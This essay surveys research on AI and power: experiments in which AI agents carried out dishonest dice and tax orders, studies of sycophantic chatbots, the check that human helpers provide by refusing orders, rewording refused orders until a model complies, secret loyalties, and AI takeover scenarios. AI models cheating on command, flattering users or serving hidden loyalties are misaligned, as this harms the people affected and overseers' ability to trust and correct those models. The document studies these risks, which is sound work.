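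Directors have financial reasons to hesitate before halting a release, even if they own no shares. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), and a halt could reduce what the Foundation has to spend on its charitable work. In June 2026 OpenAI also filed confidential papers that would let it sell shares to the public, though it had not settled on a date (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). A public listing would add many shareholders who might object to a halt.

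Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, divides control differently. Stokel-Walker reports that its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. An independent trust can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they have one less reason to approve a risky release, but the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, called relying on five trustees for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

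## People who act through AI systems

Only a few people run AI companies, but anyone with an account can now hand a task to an AI system. Researchers have begun to study how this affects people's honesty and judgement. The participants are ordinary users, and the stakes are usually just a few cents or the outcome of a quarrel, so the results are only indirect evidence about people with great power.

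### Dice and a dial

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid Americans to report ten die rolls, at one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35 points, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a 6 earned 60. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to leave the reporting to a simple computer program.

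| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Specified what to report for each number | 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

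A second experiment, with 801 participants, let those offered a program choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues think vague goals make cheating easier because they let people avoid seeing themselves as liars. A person writing a rule to report every 1 as a 6 has to spell out the lie, but they can turn a dial towards profit and leave the method to the machine. A sales director who would never tell staff to lie about a product might tell an AI system to raise sales by 20% and not ask how.

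Bendahan and colleagues assumed in their model of leaders that power makes breaking a norm less uncomfortable. In the dice experiment, the method of delegation seems to have reduced that discomfort without changing the most anyone could gain. This looks like a release effect, since most people probably already wanted a few more cents.

The 15% honesty figure probably exaggerates how many people set out to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so 14% of people would have counted as honest if everyone had set it at random. The overall pattern held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls instead of these categories, and when they reworded the ends of the dial. But some participants may still have seen choosing a setting as harmless, and not as a decision to lie.

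### Orders to cheat

In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned more if they followed their instructions. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. They didn't ask the AI to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human agents to. Being able to write a vague request evidently tempted people less than the dial had.

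Köbis and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a tax. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and give 35% of it to the Red Cross. Those instructing a machine wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for those instructing a person.

Human and machine agents differed much more in their behavior than in the instructions they received. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Machines carried out about 95% of such requests in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. Subtle differences in wording don't explain the gap, because machines mostly obeyed instructions written for people, and many people refused instructions written for machines.

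The economist Agne Kajackaite, who was not involved, told Scientific American that the research was "well executed". Its main limitation now is that the AI models it used are old (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3). The best models of late 2026 are far more capable and may refuse more or less often.

Even if people are no more willing to give dishonest orders to machines than to other people, easier delegation could lead them to give more orders. If a firm's managers give 100 dishonest orders to staff who carry out 40% of them, the result is 40 dishonest acts. If they give 300 such orders to machines that carry out 95%, the result is 285. But after trying both human and machine agents, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

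Some of the harm comes from delegation in general. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an older experiment in which people dividing money tended to choose human agents who would give the least away. But the paper itself found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative. In a collective risk dilemma, everyone may lose if the group contributes too little, so a selfish agent can also hurt the person who chose it, whereas cheating in the dice and tax tasks only brought a gain. The effect of delegation on conduct may therefore depend heavily on who bears the loss.

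### Advice from a flatterer

Mao's officials had careers to protect when they told him what he wanted to hear. AI systems can flatter even people who have no power, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, because companies train them partly on users' approval.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The tests included 2,000 online forum posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

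Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in such a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Participants rated how right they thought they were, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table gives the difference, on seven-point scales, between participants whose behaviour was endorsed and those whose behaviour was criticised.

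| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | -1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply said to come from AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | -1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | -0.49 (10% lower) |

The effect was smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people had already formed a view of them. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and did not check whether anyone later apologised. Participants rated the flattering replies as better, and those who read them or talked to the flattering chatbot were about 13% more willing to use it again.

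These experiments had no neutral group, a weakness Schaerer and colleagues also found in much of the research on power. Flattery may have made people stubborn, but criticism may also have made them unusually contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Criticism may therefore explain part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found, although flattery could make people less willing to apologise without making them blame the other person more.

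Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with a neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But they did not become less intellectually humble, or rate themselves more highly compared with the average person. Flattery might still inflate people's self-image over years, or in someone whom nobody else dares to contradict.

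Warning people about a chatbot's flattery doesn't seem to help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot about a real quarrel in their lives. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot, but did not reliably make them less convinced they were in the right or more willing to repair the quarrel. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small benefit.

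An executive who replaces argumentative colleagues with a flattering AI system could therefore lose a source of correction, even if they know it flatters them. Many people might choose such a system. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one.

### Do AI users feel more powerful?

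If using AI makes people feel powerful, the research on the sense of power might apply to them. Beacock, Xu and colleagues interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026). Many said AI had made them more capable, for example by helping them write better e-mails or manage their emotions. Fewer felt it had made them better able to influence institutions, and one spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. The study had no control group, and it was about being able to act, which is different from having power over other people.

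*Can the Internet of Things Persuade Me?* (Kang, Kim and Wang, 2022) came closer to measuring power over someone, in an experiment with 334 people. Participants used an app whose virtual assistant acted either as a butler, calling them "master", or as a companion, calling them "friend" or "buddy". The butler made people feel more powerful only when the app controlled a whole smart home rather than just a fridge, and even then the power they felt was over household devices.

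AI can also weaken people's sense that their work is their own. Penn State reports an experiment in which copying and pasting AI-generated answers reduced participants' feelings of ownership by nearly 20%. Surveys alone would not show whether using AI makes people feel powerful, because people who already feel powerful may use AI more. *Feeling powerful and less emotional* reports that a sense of power makes people less averse to AI services. None of these studies shows that AI makes users feel powerful over other people, or that such a feeling makes them behave worse.

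### Helpers who could refuse

AI could change what powerful people do without changing how they feel, by replacing the soldiers, clerks and engineers who might refuse an order. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Leaders of projects that large have to convince their workers that the work is at least acceptable, but they might not have to convince anyone if AI did the work.

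Suppose an abusive order needs 100 helpers, and each refuses with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%. More generally, if *n* helpers each refuse with probability *r*, the chance is

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If obedient AI replaces some of the helpers, the chance rises quickly.

| Human helpers still needed | Chance that all of them obey |
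|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 0 | 100% |

Automation can therefore remove most of the check while people still do some of the jobs. Automating 90 of the 100 jobs raises the chance that the order is carried out in full from less than 1% to 60%.

This calculation overstates how much of a check human helpers usually are, because it assumes that a single refusal stops the order. If 90 out of 100 helpers are enough, the order succeeds about 99% of the time.

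Each helper's decision is also likely to depend on what the others do. Refusal spreads because a soldier who sees others lower their rifles runs less risk by joining them. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave together after Altman's dismissal. Obedience can spread in the same way, since after Mao had Peng Dehuai dismissed, other officials had good reason to keep quiet about hunger.

Suppose, for example, that helpers are in an obedient mood nine times out of ten, and each then refuses with a probability of 1%. The rest of the time they are close to mutiny, and each refuses with a probability of 41%. The average refusal rate is still 5%, but the results are very different.

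| How helpers decide | Order succeeds if all 100 must obey | Order succeeds if 90 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.6% | 99% |
| In a shared mood | 33% | 90% |

When helpers share a mood, their refusals tend to bunch together. If every helper is indispensable, this weakens the check on the ruler, because about a third of the time nobody refuses. But most rulers can replace a few clerks or soldiers, so only a mass refusal can stop an order, and a shared mood strengthens the check by making one more likely. AI would therefore mainly remove the threat of a mutiny or general strike.

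Nobody knows how often people refuse orders to do wrong. Most of the human agents in the dice and tax experiments refused to cheat by the maximum amount, but they lost only a small bonus, while a soldier who refuses may go to prison or be shot. Rulers also promote people who obey. Leopold's sentries and many Chinese officials carried out terrible policies, and some were crueller than their orders required. An AI system that followed orders exactly would at least not add to their cruelty.

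A ruler who acts through AI systems would still need some people for a while to build data centres, make chips and repair equipment. They could refuse to work for an abusive ruler, but a strike by chip makers might take months to have any effect, whereas soldiers can stop an attack at once by refusing to fire.

### AI systems that refuse

Developers could restore part of the check by building AI systems that refuse abusive orders. Köbis and colleagues tried to make their machine agents refuse by adding reminders to the instructions. A general statement that dishonesty is wrong made GPT-4 mostly refuse to cheat on the dice task, but the other three models mostly still obeyed. An explicit ban on misreporting the dice worked best, but only when the researchers added it to the end of the user's message. This helps little in practice, because a user who wants to cheat can leave the ban out. The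 refusal would have to come from the system's training or from instructions that the user can't change.

A hundred copies of the same AI model would also not be equivalent to a hundred people. Suppose each person or copy refuses a certain kind of order 5% of the time, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The order would succeed 95% of the time if the copies all respond alike, compared with 0.6% of the time if a hundred people decide independently. Using models from several developers would help somewhat if the developers had trained them differently.

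A model that refused 95% of abusive orders would be a much better safeguard, but a ruler could reword a refused order and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. A soldier who refuses an order remembers it and can warn others. An AI system would need an equivalent, such as a record of refused orders that goes to a court or legislature and that the ruler can't delete.

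Whoever controls the training can also remove the refusals. 80,000 Hours warns that a government might train military AI to be loyal to a head of state rather than the law, or that someone might give it secret loyalties that are hard to detect. It suggests alignment audits, in which inspectors check what goals an AI system actually has. An audit protects the public only if the ruler can't choose the inspectors or ignore what they find.

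Buyers may not want AI that refuses. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who chose agents by their past dice reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) centers on this choice, using a model in which each kind of AI becomes common only if people adopt it. A company that sold only AI with strict moral limits might therefore lose customers to a less careful rival. The problem is worse for an army or police force, because the ruler who chooses its AI is the person the refusals are meant to restrain. A legislature would probably have to require such refusals by law while it could still enforce them.

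## Would secure power over superintelligent AI corrupt its holder?

Suppose no legislature requires AI to refuse abusive orders, and one person ends up with a superintelligence that obeys every command. Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, thinks a good outcome is more likely, though most people who know any history would expect a disaster. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026) presents his debate with a writer called cousin_it on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality. They exchanged private drafts about ten times over a month, revising them to answer each other's arguments, and still disagreed when they published.

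### Herd's case for secure power

Herd sets out his full argument in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He begins by claiming that most people are basically good, meaning that they wish others well more than they wish them harm. He thinks people in power are only modestly worse than average, and that circumstances shape people's behavior and, over time, their character.

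In his view, competing for power and fearing its loss both make people worse, but power itself does not. He argues that we can't separate these causes by studying history, because no ruler has ever been secure. Even the most powerful kings could lose their thrones, and many expected that they and their families would be tortured or killed if they did.

Herd adds that rulers have done much of their harm through ignorance and greed, and relatively little through cruelty for its own sake. One of his examples is a Soviet party chief who promised Nikita Khrushchev to triple his region's meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Another is the Russian nobility, who in his view exploited their serfs mainly for income. He says everything he knows about the serfs came from asking two AI models, so that example deserves little weight.

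A loyal superintelligence would remove all of these causes. Its holder would be safe from rivals, could get a true answer to any question, and would need nobody's labour or land. The holder could also make everyone else richer than kings at almost no expense. Herd concludes that a person with slightly more goodwill than ill will would treat others well, and would improve over decades or centuries of criticism, reflection and honest advice. "Secure power probably purifies", he writes, meaning that people's values would become more consistent. A thoroughly cruel person could therefore become more consistently cruel.

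Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and the chance that the holder is a truly horrible person who produces a horrible future at 1% to 10%. That leaves almost no room for a lasting but mediocre future, because he doubts that anyone would choose something dull and never reconsider. He stresses that he found almost no careful work on the question and that all this is "far too uncertain to bet the future on". He would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people understand it better. If the choice is between a single holder and giving such AI to many people, he favours the single holder, partly because each extra developer is another chance for someone to lose control of an AI system.

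### The case against trusting anyone

cousin_it argues from the past. Subjects have usually suffered more when their ruler had more power over them and answered to fewer people, and Leopold II is the main example. The owner of a superintelligence would not need forced labour, but being unneeded is no protection either. The early United States did not need Native Americans, and treated them terribly. A ruler rich enough to look after everyone might prefer to create new creatures, or to keep some people and discard the rest.

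According to cousin_it, good intentions would not be enough, because a benevolent ruler could still impose a religion or an ideology on everybody. A wise AI adviser would not be enough either, since rulers want advisers who agree with them. A flattering AI would then let the ruler's self-importance grow until other people seemed barely real. If several such rulers competed, those who spent the least on ordinary people would tend to win.

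Herd has a good answer to the American example. The settlers wanted land, and someone with whole galaxies to use would not need to take anyone else's. But a ruler who needs nothing from people has lost one reason to keep them alive, as well as one reason to exploit them. Leopold's companies wanted living workers to collect rubber, and Olson's stationary bandit wants productive people to tax, and in both cases that need gives people some protection.

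In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) raise a similar worry about aligned AI, by which they mean AI that tries to do what its designers or users want. They argue that a misaligned system more capable than all of humanity might take control for itself, while an aligned one would enable its designers or users to take control. They add that "plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power".

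They offer no psychological evidence for that sentence and argue instead from who gets left out. If the AI follows one person's goals, it protects other people only as far as that person cares about them. If it follows the goals of everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left out. But a designer could use the same training methods to make the AI follow a smaller group, or only the designer.

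Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match a person's current goals but need not change with them, from dynamic alignment, in which the AI's goals change whenever the person's do. If power made the holder crueller, a statically aligned AI would keep pursuing the kinder goals it started with. It would also keep pursuing the holder's early mistaken goals after the holder had grown wiser. Herd's hope that the holder will improve therefore requires dynamic alignment, but a dynamically aligned AI would carry out a corrupted holder's wishes just as faithfully.

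It could be true that no human can be trusted with this power even if most people wouldn't become tyrants. Nobody should board a plane whose pilot has a 5% chance of crashing it. Even if Herd's estimates are right, a 1% to 10% chance of a permanent catastrophe for everyone may be enough reason for no one to have this power. Hume's maxim rests on the same reasoning.

### Does security make people behave better?

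Some experiments support Herd. In studies by Maner and his colleagues, leaders who liked control sabotaged talented subordinates only when their own position was insecure. But the leaders in the money experiments had nothing to fear, and many of them still took what they could. In the second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders whose power stayed the same did not behave better over 15 decisions. Hoeft and Mill's punishers were equally safe, and their abuse grew over time when nobody could see their contributions.

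Herd could reply that an hour is too short for anyone's character to improve. He could also say that these participants had money to gain, while someone with a superintelligence would already have everything. Both replies are reasonable, but the second would mean that his conclusion depends on abundance as well as security.

The evidence from autocrats is harder to interpret. According to Bueno de Mesquita, those who survive about two years become much safer, but there is no sign that they generally govern better afterwards. Jones and Olken found that a ruler's time in office did not predict how economic growth changed after his death, and Papaioannou and van Zanden found that growth declined with longer tenure. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues found that repression increases as dictators concentrate power in themselves.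 This seems to count against Herd, but a dictator may gather power because he fears his colleagues, so the most powerful dictators aren't necessarily the most secure.

Other work suggests that threats do make rulers more violent. Dictators often give potential rivals jobs inside the regime. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor argue in *A Dictator's Toolkit* (2014) that this reduces the need for broad restrictions on the population but lets the rivals build support from within, which gives the dictator more reason to use physical violence against them. A dictator's rule can also improve. Egorov and Sonin note in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026) that Spain's Francisco Franco brought in capable economic reformers in the late 1950s, after repression had fallen drastically.

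There is fair evidence that threats make some rulers worse, but little evidence that safety makes rulers better than they would have been without power. Herd's "purifying" effect depends on the second claim.

None of these rulers was secure in Herd's sense, so they can't refute his view of secure power. One reader jokingly summed up his position as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". But the same insecurity means that past rulers can't support his view either, so Herd has to rely on general psychology.

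A holder could also be safe without feeling safe. Another reader observed that many people who face no physical danger still worry constantly about what others think of them, and that a dictator might try to control culture for the same reason. Herd agreed this was a concern but thought it much milder than the fear of being overthrown and killed. He also expects the easiest way to earn people's good opinion would be to give them what they want. A holder could have more serious fears too, such as that an engineer had secretly changed whom the AI obeys. Someone who worries about that every night may behave much like an ordinary insecure dictator, even if the AI is loyal.

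### Would the holder want honest advice?

Herd is right that fear spoils the advice rulers get. Egorov and Sonin built a mathematical model in which a ruler chooses how competent an adviser to appoint. In some periods the ruler is vulnerable and will lose power unless she adopts a safe but costly policy. The adviser receives a signal about whether she is vulnerable, which is correct with probability *θ*, from 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 1. But an adviser who can tell that the ruler is in danger can also assure her that she is safe and then join the side that overthrows her.

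Suppose the ruler is vulnerable in one period in five. A competent adviser recognises the danger 90% of the time, but half of those times he hides it from her. A mediocre adviser recognises it only 60% of the time, but always reports it, because he is never sure enough of the opposition's chances to change sides.

| Adviser | Chance that the ruler is vulnerable and gets no warning |
|---|---|
| Competent and always loyal | 20% × 10% = 2% |
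| Competent but disloyal half the time | 20% × (10% + 45%) = 11% |
| Mediocre and always loyal | 20% × 40% = 8% |

A ruler who can't get an adviser who is both competent and loyal is safer with a mediocre one. In the model, repression makes this problem worse over time. A ruler who has repressed her opponents is more likely to be executed if she loses power, so she cares more about loyalty, gets worse advice and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin use this to explain blunders such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

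A superintelligence that could not change sides would give the ruler the 2% option. This supports Herd, but in the same model the ruler listens to advice only because she could lose power by making a mistake, which is a problem for his argument. If she were never vulnerable, she would have no reason to appoint an adviser. Perfect security would remove both the fear that keeps rulers from hearing the truth and the penalty for ignoring it.

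The holder would then have to want honesty for its own sake. Herd thinks a system able to invent new technology must be good at telling truth from falsehood, so it would flatter only if asked. The holder would also remember asking, which makes this harder than ordinary self-deception. But an AI system can know the truth and still not volunteer it, especially if its makers trained it to please. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) warns that such flattery may make people with unrealistic beliefs more extreme.

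The choices of chatbot users in the study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues suggest that many people also like being flattered. cousin_it points out that rulers already object to AI that questions them, citing the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what the government does. Herd concedes that a ruler might tell the AI to flatter, particularly after people have raised painful questions.

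Honest answers from a superintelligent AI would help a ruler most with facts, such as how much grain China actually harvested under Mao. But a ruler can know the size of the harvest and still not care whether people starve. The holder of such an AI might also ask it how to cure malaria without ever asking whether one person should control the world.

An AI's advice about values also depends on who trained it. Herd expects most people who reflect long enough to end up wanting freedom and well-being for others, while keeping plenty for themselves. A reader replied that a superintelligence could just as easily lead its owner towards Confucianism, Christianity or an ideology it had designed to be persuasive. If so, the people who trained the AI might have more influence over the future than the person who gives it orders.

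### What cheap generosity can and can't fix

The part of Herd's argument that owes least to past rulers concerns the price of kindness. Suppose a ruler values each unit of other people's welfare at *w* units of his own. A gift that brings others a benefit *B* and costs him *c* is worth making if

*wB* > *c*

A rather selfish ruler might have a *w* of 0.01. He would value a benefit of 1,000 units at 10, so he would refuse to give up 50 units for it but would gladly give up 1. A superintelligence could bring *c* close to zero, so even weak goodwill would be enough. This is a sound answer to the worry about greed, and greed explains much of what Leopold did.

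This doesn't help if the ruler is indifferent to other people, because when *w* is zero, no gift is worth even a moment's attention. If *w* is negative, the ruler enjoys other people's suffering, and a superintelligence makes that suffering easy to cause as well.

The wish to dominate is harder to place, because a ruler can wish people well and still want them beneath him. Free and prosperous people might criticise him, ignore him or refuse to admire him. If *d* is what he feels he loses when others become more independent, he will help only if

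*wB* > *c* + *d*

With the same figures and a *d* of 20, he would refuse to help even if helping cost nothing. He would not give people a vote, but he might still feed and house everyone, since that need not make them independent.

Herd lists the desire for adulation and active power among the risks, but thinks that admiration loses much of its appeal when people have no choice about giving it. That is probably true for many people, but plenty of dictators have put up statues of themselves. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* treats the desire for dominance as a product of natural selection, which shaped humans but not AI. If that is right, the owner of a perfectly obedient AI might want to dominate others even though the AI itself would not.

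In an experiment by Fast, Halevy and Galinsky, participants given power but low status chose more demeaning tasks for a partner than other participants did. They would have lost nothing by choosing kinder tasks, so greed can't explain the choice. This is a single study with trivial stakes, but someone who had just seized control of the world might well be in the same position, with a lot of power and very little respect.

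cousin_it sees evidence of indifference in the fact that rich countries allow homelessness they could easily prevent. This is weaker than it looks. No individual can end homelessness alone, voters disagree about how to do it, and each taxpayer can wait for others to pay. A single holder of superintelligence would face none of these obstacles, so people's failure to act together says little about what one of them would do alone.

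### Who would get there, and what they would do first

Herd's average person may never hold such power. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report on how a small group could seize power with AI, considers leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try. Such people have already won many contests for power, and they would have to win another to seize control with AI.

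In the discussion after the debate, Herd guessed that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but agreed that such people are more common in positions of power. If the share is 1%, his upper estimate of 10% implies that they are 11 times as likely as anyone else to end up in control (11 / (11 + 99)). If they had a threefold advantage at each of three stages of a career, they would be 27 times as likely, and the chance that the person in control is sadistic would rise to 21%. But Herd notes that people often gain power because others trust them, which would lower that chance. Nobody has measured either effect among those likely to control advanced AI, so his range is a guess, though a plausible one.

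He also relies on the holder having a very long time to improve. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that the holder asks the AI for help in becoming wiser. After 300 years, the chance that this has happened is about 95%. But one reader of the debate pointed out that the holder might make some other drastic request first, such as a change to his own mind that leaves him uninterested in wisdom. If the chance of that is 3% a year, the holder has only a 25% chance of ever reaching the better request, however long he lives. More generally, if the yearly chances of the two requests are *a* and *b*, the better one comes first with probability

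*a* / (*a* + *b*)

Extra time helps only if early mistakes are reversible. Herd expects few people to lock themselves in, because doing so means giving up freedom. But in the first month a ruler could also do irreversible things to other people, such as killing them.

### One amplified person among many, or one without rivals

People whom AI makes more powerful today are not in the position Herd describes. An executive with a thousand AI agents still has to deal with competitors, customers, courts and tax inspectors, and usually rents the AI from a company that can cut off access. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call power concentration "extreme" only when AI lets one person or a small group severely disempower most people in a way nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The table compares both positions with those of past rulers.

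| | Past rulers | One amplified person among many | One unrivalled holder of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A country or an empire | A company, a campaign or an office | Possibly everyone |
| Speed | Officials took days or months to carry out orders | AI acts quickly, but banks, courts and voters take time | Possibly too fast for anyone to object |
| Permanence | Coups, wars and successors could undo a ruler's work | Rivals and courts can undo most of it | Possibly no one could undo it |
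| Dependence on subjects | High: soldiers, workers and taxpayers | High: staff, customers and AI suppliers | Little or none |
| Quality of advice | Poor where subordinates were afraid | Mixed: flattering AI, but also frank colleagues | Excellent, if the holder wants it and the AI is honest |
| Lifespan | Every reign ended | Ordinary | Much longer reigns, or AI that enforces a dead ruler's wishes |

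The evidence about officeholders applies well to someone who is one of many people amplified by AI. Like a Brazilian mayor or a diplomat in New York, such a person has wide discretion and faces rules that someone may or may not enforce. Audits, transparency and the threat of losing a position should restrain them roughly as they restrain officials, provided inspectors can keep up with the speed of AI.

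Much less of the evidence applies to a holder with no rivals. Besides the need for willing helpers, Stead and Hobbs list two other limits on past rulers that AI could weaken: rulers depended on ordinary people's work, which gave those people bargaining power, and rulers eventually died and were replaced. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that a dictator could suppress uprisings with loyal drones and robots. The evidence that penalties restrain officials would then show which restraint had been lost, but not how to replace it. Experiments with leaders whom nobody could punish are closer to this situation, but those leaders controlled a few dollars for an hour.

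The difference between the two positions also explains much of why Herd and cousin_it disagree about spreading AI widely. If each of 100 people has a 1% chance of being malevolent, the chance that at least one of them is malevolent is 63%. With 1,000 people it is above 99.99%. Giving AI to many people therefore makes it almost certain that at least one of them is malevolent, but the others might be able to stop that person.

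Herd doubts that they could. He compares strong AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon, because its owner could use it to design new weapons and better AI. He thinks defenders would have to defeat every kind of attack, which would take surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold absolute power anyway. cousin_it replies that defences improve too, so someone else's AI could cure a virus made in a basement, and thinks that spreading power to the people it affects has usually turned out well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated and widespread access are both unsafe unless people can hold the users to account and contest their decisions.

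Herd later wrote that he and cousin_it had mostly been making separate points, and that people should neither leave superintelligence to an elite nor give everyone AI capable of taking over. Both would rather have AI that follows human morality than AI that follows orders, if anyone builds it at all. If it has to follow orders, Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person. If every order needed the consent of five people, and each had an independent 10% chance of being horrible, all five would be horrible in only 1 in 100,000 cases. But people who seize power together choose one another, so their characters would not be independent, and the consent rule would last only until one of them could get the AI to obey him alone.
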